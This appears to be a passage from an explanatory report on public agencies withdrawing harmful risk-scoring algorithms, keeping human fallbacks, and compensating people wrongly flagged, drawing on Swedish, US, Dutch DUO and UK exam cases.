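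The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could check whether the model complied with the AI Act, and that new absence data from employers should make its checks accurate enough without the model. That may be true, but the timing suggests that the inspection contributed to the decision. The authority closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, so the people the model had wrongly selected got no ruling they could use.

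The University of Michigan's hospital acted much faster. In April 2020 it paused its sepsis alerts within four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained of too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later reported that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been right. The nurses could see every alert and complain directly to the people who ran the system, whereas parents in Sweden could not find out how many people the model there had flagged.

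Outside pressure often ends the use of a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which succeeded. Most of the organisations involved in those 24 gave up the algorithm voluntarily. Oregon, for example, decided to drop a child-welfare tool two weeks after a critical news story. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often years. The sample consists of well-documented cases, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed, and it probably omits quieter decisions to stop.

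### A fallback that works

The office cannot switch off a system if it has no other way to do the work. It also may not get to choose when the system stops. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

Random selection is a simple fallback, and it treats groups alike. But it finds far fewer overpayments than the model does. If the office kept up 1,440 investigations a year, about 1,267 of them would be needless instead of 720, so it should investigate fewer claims while the model is off. Caseworkers might find more overpayments than random selection would, but they have biases too, as Amsterdam found, and they lose practice if the model always chooses for them. The office could have them select claims without the model for one week every few months. This would keep them in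 practice and show whether the model still does better than they do.

### Finding and repaying the people already harmed

Stopping a system protects only future claimants. Among the cases Johnson and colleagues examined where a system had been in use, most organisations never reconsidered their past decisions, and few paid compensation. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. British exam boards did better when they withdrew all the grades an algorithm had set in 2020 and replaced them with teachers' assessments.

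The case of the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows how slow a remedy can be even when the government accepts that it is owed. DUO used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which students to visit at home to check that they lived away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. After journalists reported that nearly all the accused students represented by lawyers had migrant backgrounds, the education minister suspended the algorithm, and DUO began choosing homes at random (Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*).

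The government decided to refund everyone instead of examining each accusation, because it did not want to trap students in legal disputes (Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded*, 2024). Some students who had broken the rules presumably got their money back too, but nobody had to prove their innocence years later. The government set aside €61 million, including €14 million for administration. DUO warned that repayment might take several years, and its letters did not mention discrimination (Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*). In April 2026 the government added compensation of up to €2,000 for each student (Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*).

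The benefits office can act faster if it has kept good records. Suppose it discovers that the tax office's new income figures have distorted scores for seven months. It can recalculate every score from that period with the old definition of income and list the people who were flagged only because of the new figures. It should write to all of them, including those who never appealed, explain what went wrong, cancel any debt or penalty based on the error, and repay what it took. It should also correct their files before it trains another model.
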